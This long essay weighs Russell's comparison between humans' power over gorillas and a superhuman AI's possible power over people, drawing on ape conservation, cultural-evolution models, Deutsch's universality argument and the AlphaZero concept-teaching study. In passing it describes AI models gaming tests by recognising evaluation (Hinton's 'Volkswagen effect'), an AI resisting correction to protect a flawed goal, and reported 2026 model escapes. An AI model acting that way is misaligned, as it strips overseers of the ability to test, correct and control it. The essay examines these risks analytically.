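Very little of the harm to apes came from anyone wanting fewer of them. Farmers clear forest to grow crops, and in The Independent (Uganda)'s *426 chimpanzees share habitat with mountain gorillas*, James Byamukama of the Jane Goodall Institute Uganda warns that single-crop plantations and large-scale agriculture are replacing varied forest. Armed groups in eastern Congo harm apes while fighting other people. Poachers kill apes deliberately, but they do it for meat or money, and they would lose their source of both if the species disappeared.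 Disease is the clearest case of unintended harm, because gorillas can catch human illnesses from people who come close, including people who mean them well. These cases fit Russell's account of the danger from machines, in which a powerful system harms people by pursuing something else.

The mountain gorillas' recovery also depended on what people wanted. Communities near the parks receive a share of the money visitors pay to see gorillas, which gives them a reason to tolerate the animals. Trackers monitor the gorillas' health. Armed people killed the mother of a gorilla called Mafuko when Mafuko was four. When Mafuko gave birth to twins in Congo's Virunga National Park in early 2026, the park promised extra monitoring and protection for them.

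The two subspecies are close relatives, and people are as far ahead of one in intelligence as of the other, yet one has recovered while the other has lost more than half its number. The human lead in intelligence explains why the fate of both depends so heavily on people, but the outcomes differed because of money, wars, and whether anyone was guarding the forest. So if the analogy holds, we should expect a superhuman AI's goals and circumstances to matter a great deal to what happens to people. Human survival might also depend on the AI having some use for people, as tourism gives Ugandans a use for gorillas.

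Russell's phrase "deign to allow" makes human control of the apes sound more deliberate than it is. Rangers and poachers want opposite things, and governments can't protect gorillas in territory they don't control. But these divisions among humans have done little to protect the apes, which cannot bargain with either side, and much of the damage happened without anyone deciding to cause it. Similarly, people might fare no better among many competing AIs than under one.

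### Where people differ from gorillas

The most obvious difference between the gorillas' situation and ours is that gorillas did not design humans, and their ancestors had no say in what humans would want. Russell makes the same point when he compares AI with the arrival of an alien civilization and notes that AI is "something over which we have some say". This is a strong objection to any argument that treats the gorillas' fate as a forecast of ours.

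The strength of the gorilla comparison depends on how much control developers have over an AI's goals. They train the AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Ngo argues that we should think of training objectives as tools for shaping an AI's motivations, rather than as specifications of what people want. A developer could therefore choose an objective carefully and still get an AI with different goals.

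The 2026 escapes show that this gap is more than theoretical. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told CNN that the models were "amoral" rather than evil and were only trying to complete their goals, which is close to Russell's Midas problem. But the companies also discovered and disclosed what their models had done, and gorillas could not have done the same with early humans.

People can also examine and test AI before relying on it, whereas gorillas could learn about humans only by meeting them. Hinton expects this advantage to shrink because he thinks AI systems may move to more efficient languages that people can't follow. He doubts that people have much time left to intervene while they still understand the systems. He also warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which an AI recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behaviour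 to pass. The value of testing therefore depends on whether tests improve as quickly as the systems do.

Unlike gorillas, people also have laws, governments and companies, and have been debating the danger for decades before any machine could take control. Ngo counts cooperation among the things that could prevent the outcome he fears. But the institutions that could restrain AI are also competing to build it, and Hinton complains that the big technology companies focus too much on winning. Advance warning doesn't guarantee action either. Russell imagines a superior alien civilization giving notice that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message.

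These differences seem to me to rule out treating the gorillas' history as a prediction, but they don't answer Russell's question. People have ways of keeping control that gorillas never had, and nobody yet knows whether those will be enough.

### Weaker creatures that steer stronger ones

Hinton has looked for cases in which the less intelligent party is in charge, and in late 2024 he said that the only one he knew was a mother and her baby. Two letters to the Guardian, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), disputed this. Rachel Withers accused Hinton of "aspect blindness", and George Burt raised slavery and political oppression.

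Burt's examples matter for premise 3 because slaveholders and tyrants have used weapons, laws and organization to rule over many people more intelligent than themselves. But rulers and ruled belonged to the same species, so these cases provide little evidence about control across a much larger gap in ability.

Pets and parasites can influence creatures more intelligent than themselves. A cat can get its owner to feed it and pay for its medical treatment, though the owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. The rabies virus has no mind, but it can make an infected dog more likely to bite, which spreads the virus. So influencing a more intelligent creature does not always require intelligence. However, the virus evolved this ability over many generations, and people would need to find a comparable way to influence AI within years. They do have the advantage of being able to shape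 the AI during training.

Hinton proposes using that advantage to give AI something like a mother's instincts. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." A mother is far more capable than her baby, but its crying can determine what she does because she is disposed to care for it. In Tenerife, Hinton explained why an AI able to rewrite its own code might keep such a disposition. A mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, since she knows the baby would suffer.

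This is the reasoning of Russell's coffee example, applied to a goal that people like. A machine that cares about people would have a reason to protect its own caring, but a machine with a slightly wrong version of care would have the same reason to protect that version, and would resist correction. A commenter under the post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* worries about a near miss in which the AI resembles a narcissistic parent who uses the child for its own gratification. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system consistently puts human safety first. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, partly because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants, and developers would have to produce it some other way.

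Even if the proposal worked, it would answer a narrower question than Russell's. A baby gets food and protection but has neither supremacy nor autonomy, and humanity, unlike a real baby, would never grow up. The same commenter objects that this would permanently infantilize people. Mountain gorillas already live under a milder form of the arrangement. Trackers watch over their health, but the gorillas have no say in the park's rules. Russell's own proposal sets a higher standard, because he includes among human preferences the wish not to become so dependent on machines that people lose their abilities.

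## The view that culture and cooperation made humans powerful

Russell's question depends on premise 3, that intelligence explains human power. Some anthropologists, psychologists and historians reject this premise. They accept that a person can work out many things that a chimpanzee cannot, but they think one person's intelligence achieves little alone. In their view, humans became powerful by learning from one another, keeping what earlier generations had learned, and cooperating in very large numbers.

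In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any rise in innate intelligence. He also complains that people who fear superintelligence assume it will have superpowers and rarely examine what those powers would be or how it would get them.

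Chapman puts the change too late and understates the power of early humans. DeLong's *What is man that thou art mindful* quotes an account of Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in Israel where early humans hunted large game, cooked on hearths and made complex tools 750,000 years ago. Muthukrishna and Henrich's *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) notes that people had colonized most of the planet's major ecosystems, from rainforest to tundra, by about 12,000 years ago. This still supports Chapman's main point, because the paper attributes the spread largely to culture, in the form of new tools and social practices, and only partly to genetic adaptation.

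### Joint goals and teaching

Many animals pass on habits. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, mention 39 chimpanzee traditions, including ways of using tools and grooming, that are customary in some populations and absent in others. A single clever chimpanzee might have worked out how to crack nuts with a hammer and anvil. Human culture is also cumulative, meaning that each generation inherits knowledge and tools and improves them, eventually producing things no one person could have invented, such as satellites.

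Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies children and apes, traces the difference between humans and chimpanzees to what he calls shared intentionality, the ability and motive to form joint goals and attend to things together. When two people carry a log, each knows that both want to move it, and each adjusts to help the other. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees understand a good deal about what others want but have little urge to share a goal.

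Joint goals make teaching possible, because a learner who assumes that the other person is trying to help can treat a gesture as information. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about* describes a proposal by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely that humans have special adaptations for this kind of teaching, which they call natural pedagogy. A teacher who says "Look at what I am doing with this stick!" directs the learner to the steps that matter, which helps when the learner cannot see why a technique works. People also copy actions, not just results, as they must to tie a Windsor knot. In one experiment, preschool children copied more exactly when an adult presented the actions as a convention rather than as a way to get something done.

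Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that even imitation and the ability to infer what other people think and feel are "cognitive gadgets", skills that children learn from those around them, much as they learn to read. In her view, people's genes give them more general advantages, such as a more tolerant temperament, closer attention to other people and a greater capacity for learning and memory. Tomasello thinks genetic evolution played a larger part in producing the social skills themselves. If Heyes is right, comparing a chimpanzee with an educated adult exaggerates the biological difference, because much of the adult's intelligence is a product of culture.

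### Faithful copying

Teaching and imitation matter because a group cannot improve a skill that it keeps losing. Suppose a skill passes along a line of people, each copying the one before. Each copy succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure ends the tradition. The chance that the first failure comes at the *k*th copy is *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*), so the average number of copies up to and including the failure is 1/(1 − *p*). Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles this average from 10 copies to 20.

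Ngo uses this example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and credits the underlying idea to Lewis and Laland. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error rate, which determines how long the tradition lasts. The effect is larger for traditions that must last longer. For example, the chance of getting through 50 copies rises from about 0.5 percent to 7.7 percent, a factor of fifteen. People therefore have far more time to improve a skill or combine it with another one.

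Traditions seldom pass down through a single line of learners. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) show in *One cultural parent makes no culture* that if everyone learns from just one person, the share of people with a skill is multiplied each generation by *p*, the chance that a learner copies it successfully, and the skill eventually disappears. They think fidelity as high as 0.9 is rare even among humans. Birdsong, generally considered one of the most faithfully copied animal traditions, has an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation. Traditions survive because learners have several chances. If each learner tries to copy *n* people chosen at random, and a share *x* of the population has the skill, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − *px*)^*n*. The skill can persist only if *p* × *n* is greater than 1.

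In this version too, a slight improvement in copying can decide whether a tradition exists. If each person has two teachers, the population loses the skill entirely when *p* is 0.50 or less. The share of people with the skill settles at about 33 percent when *p* is 0.55 and about 56 percent when it is 0.60.

Lewis and Laland simulated how a group's whole stock of skills changes. Each group started with two of ten possible simple skills and went through 5,000 events. In each event, the group either invented another simple skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Lewis and Laland used the probability of loss to represent how accurately people copy skills, since people lose badly copied skills sooner. Culture did not build up when this probability was above 0.5. It built up a little at 0.5 and far more at 0.4.

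The threshold is 0.5 because of the model's arithmetic, so the figure is not evidence about brains in particular. Still, any real group must have some point at which it begins to gain skills faster than it loses them. In the model, every event except a loss adds one skill, so a group with loss probability *r* gains 1 − 2*r* skills per event on average. At 0.6 it loses skills faster than it adds them, while at 0.4 it gains about one skill every five events, or roughly 1,000 over the run. Lewis and Laland also varied the four rates independently, and loss was still the most important.

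They acknowledge that nobody had data on how faithfully different species copy, so the simulation shows that a modest improvement in copying could have started cumulative culture, but not whether it did. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, question whether faithful transmission requires precise imitation. An exact copy of someone's movements may fail when conditions change, and a learner who combines copying with trial and error may preserve the skill better.

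A species that hardly learns from others may gain nothing from a small cognitive improvement. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned from one another evolved large brains under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 percent accurate. Populations that mostly learned alone, which is the more plausible starting point, needed accuracy close to 100 percent. The paper warns that its assumptions may exaggerate this difference, but the simulations suggest that a small cognitive change has a large cultural effect only in a species already close to the threshold.

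### Accumulation and division of labour

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna call a society connected by social learning a collective brain. They argue that most inventions come from luck, small improvements or combining existing ideas, and that the lone genius is mostly a myth. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection after reading the same essays by Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin partly by luck, but also because his culture had prepared him to recognize what the mould was doing.

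Henrich has a model of why group size matters. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person, and the average learner falls short by an amount α, which is smaller when copying is more faithful. β measures how much learners vary. If their results follow the lopsided bell curve that Henrich assumed, the best of *N* learners will on average be β ln *N* above the average learner. The top skill therefore changes by β ln *N* − α per generation, and rises only if the group has more than *e*^(α/β) learners. If α is five times β, the group needs about 148. If better teaching reduces α by a fifth, it needs about 55.

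The model assumes that learners can identify the most skilled person and have access to them. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that a group needs variety, because if everyone copies the same person in the same way, nobody makes the rare mistake that turns out to be an improvement. They cite experiments and historical cases in which larger groups had more complex skills.

As knowledge accumulates, it eventually exceeds what one person can learn, so people specialize and depend on strangers for the rest. The historian Yuval Noah Harari considers this cooperation among strangers the main source of human power. In *Sapiens*, he observes that ants cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, and that chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only with those they know well. Humans cooperate flexibly in large numbers, which Harari explains by their belief in common stories such as gods, nations and money. For example,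 two people who have never met can trade because both trust the same currency.

Greater intelligence does not automatically bring this kind of cooperation. According to Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, smarter primates are better at cheating, and smaller groups give them fewer chances to cheat. Chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups larger than a hundred, while baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred. Humans had to control cheating in some other way. Muthukrishna and Henrich credit social norms, which people enforce on each other and later write into laws. Marriage rules, for example, bind families together and give people obligations to their in-laws. Their later paper, *What makes us smart* (2023), describes political, legal and scientific institutions as turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

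### One gifted machine

If this account is right, building one machine more intelligent than any person would be more like the birth of one gifted person than the arrival of a new species. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that big-brained explorers have often died in unfamiliar places because they lacked the local people's knowledge. They also note that Einstein evaluated devices for synchronizing time while working at a patent office, and that time synchronization later appeared in his thought experiments. He also travelled regularly to meet the leading scientists of his day. On this view, he owed his achievements partly to his place in a network, which Yudkowsky's line of brain designs leaves out.

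In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding applies this view to AI takeoff. He writes that human knowledge and technology grew mostly because of "what happened between and around brains". He argues that people who credit changes inside individual brains are likely to expect too much from a comparable improvement inside one machine, and so to overestimate the chance that a single AI project will suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Vinding does not think this justifies complacency about AI, and he wants more attention to institutions and other broad influences.

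This view weakens the conclusion about how fast AI would advance more than the conclusion about how capable it could become. A gifted machine might need the rest of the economy for chips, electricity and experiments, in which case others would partly set its pace. But the analogy with a gifted person is limited. Unlike an explorer who is helpless without local knowledge, a language model begins with much of what humanity has written down, more than any person could read in a lifetime.

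### The capacity for culture is a cognitive trait

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that humans have culture because of the kind of minds they have. A chimpanzee can grow up in a human home, surrounded by speech and tools, and still not learn to talk. Something in a human child's brain makes the difference. Tomasello thinks it is a specialized social skill, while Heyes thinks it is a greater capacity for general learning.

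The culture theorists' own work supports the reply that cumulative culture depends on individual intelligence. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's simulation, cumulative culture was more likely to begin among "smart ancestors" who were already good at learning alone, because they had built up knowledge worth copying. Muthukrishna and Henrich also say that being able to work out what others are thinking helps people copy more faithfully. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends as much on cognitive flexibility as on accurate copying. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that writing and other cultural technologies work only because individual people can form new beliefs and goals and revise them.

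Brains and culture also influenced each other, which makes it hard to separate their contributions to human power. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that large brains evolved mainly to acquire and store useful knowledge. In turn, knowledge of cooking and better hunting helped provide the extra calories that large brains needed. If so, culture caused part of the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees.

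This reply keeps a version of premise 3, in which a difference between minds explains the difference in power mainly through what it allowed groups to do. In his version, Ngo separates general cognitive skills, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He gives a 40 percent chance that other species lack advanced cultural skills mainly because these are of little use without human-level general and social skills. If so, gradual progress in general and social skills could make culture suddenly valuable, and AI might go through a similar change. He gives 45 percent to Christiano's explanation that evolution did not select directly for cultural skills. The two estimates are too close to settle which explanation is right. The culture view still provides one of the better explanations of how an abrupt AI takeoff could happen, even though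 it seems to count against one.

### AI systems as a group

The second reply is that AI can also work as a group. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for, and the copies can work in parallel and exchange results. Software copies a model's parameters exactly, so *p* in the copying example is effectively 1 and the tradition never ends. Teaching someone a profession takes years, while a developer who improves one model can give the improvement to every copy at once. On this argument, AI could inherit the group advantage that humans took hundreds of thousands of years to build.

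Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work with a research team at Google, develop a version of this argument in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the idea of a single self-improving mind and argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of connecting minds. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to rebuild all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and they call the system "functionally more intelligent than he was".

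Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step in this sequence, because language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can now split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. A copy that meets a difficult subproblem can start its own group. They also find something like a group inside individual models. In an earlier study, they reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce internal debates between different viewpoints. They also found that encouraging this conversational style improved the models' accuracy. The debates emerged during training, although developers had rewarded the models only for accurate reasoning.

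If that finding holds, it weakens the comparison between one smart machine and one gifted person, because a single machine may get some of the benefits of discussion without any partners. People can argue with themselves too, but one person cannot temporarily become a thousand researchers working in parallel.

Many copies of one model do not automatically gain the advantage of a group. The copies start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may provide much less variety than a thousand people. In Henrich's model, a group with exact copying and no variety would keep what it knew but learn nothing new. Developers could create variety by giving copies different tasks, tools or training. What one copy learns during a task also generally stays in its notes unless someone trains it into the parameters, and notes passed between agents can leave things out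 or contain errors, just as human teaching can.

Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents in mixed groups. People would be a small minority, so Evans and colleagues want rules and institutions for agents, modelled on courts and markets, in which AI systems check one another. A court works because judge, lawyer and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. They take the history of human cooperation as a reason to stop worrying about a "monolithic singularity", which they think may never exist. But gorillas came to depend on human decisions without ever facing a single superior mind, and a society made up mostly of machines could put people in the same position.

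## The view that the step from chimpanzee to human happens only once

In the essay that traces human power to what happened between brains, Vinding concludes that if humans became powerful by starting to accumulate knowledge, a machine cannot overtake them in the same way, because they have already started. This is an objection to premise 4, that AI can gain a comparable lead over humans. Even if the objection is right, machines could far outperform people, but they would be doing more of what people already do, whereas chimpanzees do not accumulate knowledge at all.

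### From none to some

Vinding singles out two human abilities, symbolic language and cumulative technology, and calls both differences "zero-to-one" because chimpanzees have neither. Symbolic language lets people represent, teach and correct complex ideas. Any educated person can learn about the history of life or the physical limits on space travel, and no chimpanzee can. Cumulative technology includes crop fields, power stations and libraries.

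He argues that nobody can take such a step twice. Astronomers already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists already know that species evolve by natural selection, and he doubts any refinement will matter as much as that discovery. People once used no energy beyond what they digested, and they now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI might raise that figure, but people keep raising it too, without becoming a new species.

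However, every first step can happen only once. The invention of writing can't be repeated, but people still went on to invent the computer. Vinding must therefore also claim that the steps still ahead are smaller than the ones already taken. He supports this by saying that current theories "work decently at explaining most of the phenomena around us". A physicist could have said much the same in 1900, before anyone knew that atoms have nuclei, yet by 1945 physicists had built a bomb that split them. Vinding could fairly answer that this was an advance of degree, because the same kind of mind made it using the same kind of science. But that would mean an advance of degree can transform the balance of power within a lifetime.

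The timing of the leap raises another difficulty. Vinding describes it as a cultural process that took thousands of years, from early humans to people today, and he supposes that early humans could have learned modern science if anyone had been able to teach them. If so, human brains had the potential for physics for most of the species' history, with almost no sign of it. People or machines could have another potential of similar importance that goes unnoticed in the same way.

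### Whether people could understand a superhuman mind

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that 13 of them did, and that two weeks of open debate followed on an email list. Vinge held that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. One participant, Hal Finney (1998), saw the appeal of the analogy that posthumans would be to people as people are to insects. If the analogy holds, trying to understand a posthuman mind looks hopeless.

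Hanson had already objected in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) that this image ignores what the sciences of mind have achieved. Researchers have concepts for describing the minds of people, animals and computers. They can use these to imagine "a zoo of possible minds", each with its own strengths and weaknesses, and to work out when someone might want to build each type. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Hanson explains that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem to lack abstract thought altogether. A mind that can think abstractly and already knows a good deal about minds can understand the general nature of minds much more capable than itself.

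Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Vinding also quotes, applies this to the most extreme case he can think of, a Matrioshka brain, which is a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and runs on its energy. Naam points out that people can already calculate how much computing it could do before the star died. They also know that two such computers could not exchange messages faster than light, so sending a question from the Sun to the nearest other star and getting an answer would take more than eight years. Because even a star's energy is finite, programs inside the computer would probably compete for it, and evolutionary theory describes the parasites and partnerships that competition tends to produce.

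Chimpanzees know nothing comparable about people, so Hanson and Naam are right that the comparison fails here. But knowing the limits of a mind is different from knowing what it will choose. Someone who knows the size of a car's fuel tank can rule out distant destinations but cannot tell where the driver is going. People who worry about losing control of AI mostly want to know about its choices. A weaker mind can also predict some things about a stronger one without understanding it, as chimpanzees may learn that farmers chase animals out of their crops without knowing what a market is. Hanson's disagreement with Vinge narrowed to something like this. In *Singularity* (1998), he found it "hard to object much" to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable", once satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

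### Three meanings of universality

Hanson's claim was that "given enough of us and enough time", people can understand just about anything important. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained at all. If so, an AI could know more than people and think faster, but no explanation would be permanently beyond them. "Universal" can mean at least three things in this debate:

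- **Computing:** people can compute whatever any computer can, given unlimited time and memory.
- **Understanding:** people can understand whatever any mind can, given enough time and aids.
- **Timely understanding:** people can understand it soon enough to affect what happens.

The claim about computing is the safest, because a person with a pencil can follow any program one instruction at a time. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion that quotes the book at length, one commenter objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, and another replies that people can make more memory as they need it. But a person can compute a result without understanding it. A third commenter could probably work out A(5, 5), a value of the Ackermann function, given an infinite notebook, and would be no closer to understanding the result. The function grows so quickly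 that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

Deutsch makes his argument about understanding in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. He replies that if human brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the limit is of some other kind, he says, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the myths of Persephone.

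The second half of this argument seems weak. Only beings cleverer than chimpanzees can explain quantum theory, yet there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch could reply that chimpanzees do not explain anything, so they have not reached the threshold that humans have. But that assumes there is only one threshold, which is what he needs to show. A commenter in the same discussion points out that nobody could notice an idea that human minds cannot form.

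The first half is stronger, and Deutsch defended it in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, by Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that any specialized part of a brain works by receiving and sending signals, so an artificial part that computed the same signals could replace it. He guesses that a sufficiently intricate rewiring could give an ape a fully human intellect, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to try. On this view, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is mostly in software.

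This view bears on the speed of AI progress as well as its limits. Deutsch expects AI to arrive in a jump from something much less powerful, and guesses that every true AI will be a person. He therefore agrees with those who expect an abrupt change, but thinks there is only one such jump and that it leads to the human level. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once proposed a test for whether a system had made the jump, in which the system would solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing.

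Patel asked whether the village idiot could have created the theory of quantum computing, and cited a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that so many people could not have defective hardware, so their difficulty must come from what they had learned and wanted to learn. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain if upbringing and choice matter most. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding, without knowing it, to some trait that twins share. He did not name the trait, and until someone finds it, Patel has the stronger argument. Still, a high correlation shows that some people learn more easily than others, not that anyone would fail with unlimited time. But nobody has unlimited time, so universality may belong to humanity as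 a whole and not to each person.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

Chess provides a rare test of whether people can learn ideas from a mind better than theirs. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that it still developed representations that match many human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

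In each position, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues recorded the activity inside its network along the chosen continuation and along others it rated worse. They searched for the simplest pattern of activity that distinguished the chosen continuation from the others at every step, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

They first tested each candidate on a student, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the finished program on the best move in positions involving the concept. They kept the concept only if the student improved on new positions after studying examples, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because the patterns did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

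All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any label or explanation of the concept, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
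|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. That pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Most chess players would never consider this plan, but anyone who knows the game can understand afterwards why it works.

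The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and they allow that the teaching may have just prompted the players to look for stranger moves. No comparison group took the second test without the teaching. The study gives weaker support to Deutsch's claim, because the researchers selected ideas that another AI could learn from a few examples, and the result is little evidence about the ideas they discarded. Even after the teaching, the best players in the world missed more than half of the puzzles. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp", which is a stronger claim than 13 selected concepts can support.

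People can also check answers that they could not have found. Finding the two factors of 8,051 by trial can take 23 divisions, one for each prime up to 83, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line without being able to invent it, and a computer can do the checking if the proof is too long. But people may still not understand why a result is true after checking it. Checking also works only where there are clear rules for each step, so it cannot establish that an AI's plan for an economy is good for the people who live in it.

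### When a difference of degree is enough

Deutsch replies that people can use the same technology to extend their own speed and memory. Patel doubted that this would be easy, but Deutsch's argument does not depend on its being easy or quick. A mind a thousand times as fast as a person's would do ten years of human thinking in less than four days, so a person may be able to understand every step it takes and still be years too late to respond.

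Memory can matter in a similar way, because a person can relate only a few facts at a time, however many a notebook can store. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* recalls being able to learn the rules for manipulating logical symbols as a small child, without any idea of what they were for. Seamless additions to the brain might eventually let the commenter understand anything, but the improved self could not explain it all to the present one.

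Small differences in reliability also compound. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, a planner who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete it about 0.6 percent of the time. A planner with 99.9 percent reliability will complete it about 90 percent of the time. Only the second planner can expect to carry out long plans, even though both are doing the same kind of thing.

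Understanding a rival also doesn't guarantee winning. By Vinding's own figures, the best human chess player would score about 1.5 percent against the best possible machine, despite knowing the rules and being able to follow most of the machine's moves afterwards. So the argument that some thresholds can be crossed only once weakens the claim that a superhuman AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. It does much less to weaken the conclusion about AI's level of ability, which requires only a lead large enough to give AI power over people.

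### What would count as a second threshold

Naam's own account of history gives a reason to doubt this view. Vinding quotes him as saying that *Homo sapiens* before symbolic reasoning would have been "totally incapable" of understanding our lives today. Those people could not have known what they were missing. Similarly, people today might feel that nothing lies beyond abstract thought even if something does.

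This doubt supports only limited conclusions. People can at least ask whether a second threshold exists, which chimpanzees presumably cannot. A possibility that no evidence could confirm or rule out is also a poor basis for a forecast, so the idea is useful only with a description of what such a threshold would look like.

A second threshold like the first would be an ability that AI had and people entirely lacked, and that people could not acquire with any amount of time, teaching or equipment. A test for one could be modelled on the AlphaZero study. Suppose a weaker AI readily learned an idea from examples, while the best human experts studied it for years with every available tool and did no better on new examples than before. One such failure might only mean that the teaching was poor, but repeated failures in many fields, with ideas that other AI systems could use, would be strong evidence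 against Deutsch.

A second threshold could also lie in how minds share knowledge. Language lets humans pass on ideas in ways chimpanzees can't. AI adds another way to share knowledge, since a model's parameters can be copied exactly, which people can't do with their own minds. This is not yet a second threshold, because developers generally copy whole models, and people can still study and test what the copies know. It would come closer if AI systems could exchange newly learned skills directly and keep building on them, because the knowledge they accumulated might then never pass through a language that people can read.

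## The view that people with AI tools are unlike chimpanzees

Deutsch thinks people can make up for slow brains and limited memories by using computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, build a broader objection to the chimpanzee-human argument on a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but slowly, and they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". On this view, people are not in the chimpanzees' position, because they build AI, choose its tasks and use it to extend what they can do, whereas chimpanzees never put humans to work.

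### Power and where it comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor start with the picture of species ranked from less to more intelligent, like the one Yudkowsky drew for his lectures. They think intelligence is too vague for comparing species, and that nobody can measure it on one scale. Their main objection is that the picture shows intelligence instead of power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People worry about AI because they might lose control of it, and control depends on power.

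People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they have far more knowledge and much better tools, and they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern people are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They conclude that humans are powerful because of their technology, not their intelligence.

This conclusion goes too far. Early and modern people have much the same brains, so comparing them shows only how much the tools add. Chimpanzees have had just as long to develop technology, but they got no further than stone hammers and probing sticks. As with culture, explaining this still requires a difference between human and chimpanzee minds.

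An AI can also use tools. Earlier inventions added to human power partly because they were of little use without a person to operate them, but an AI that can write software and run other programs may gain from new technology much as people do.

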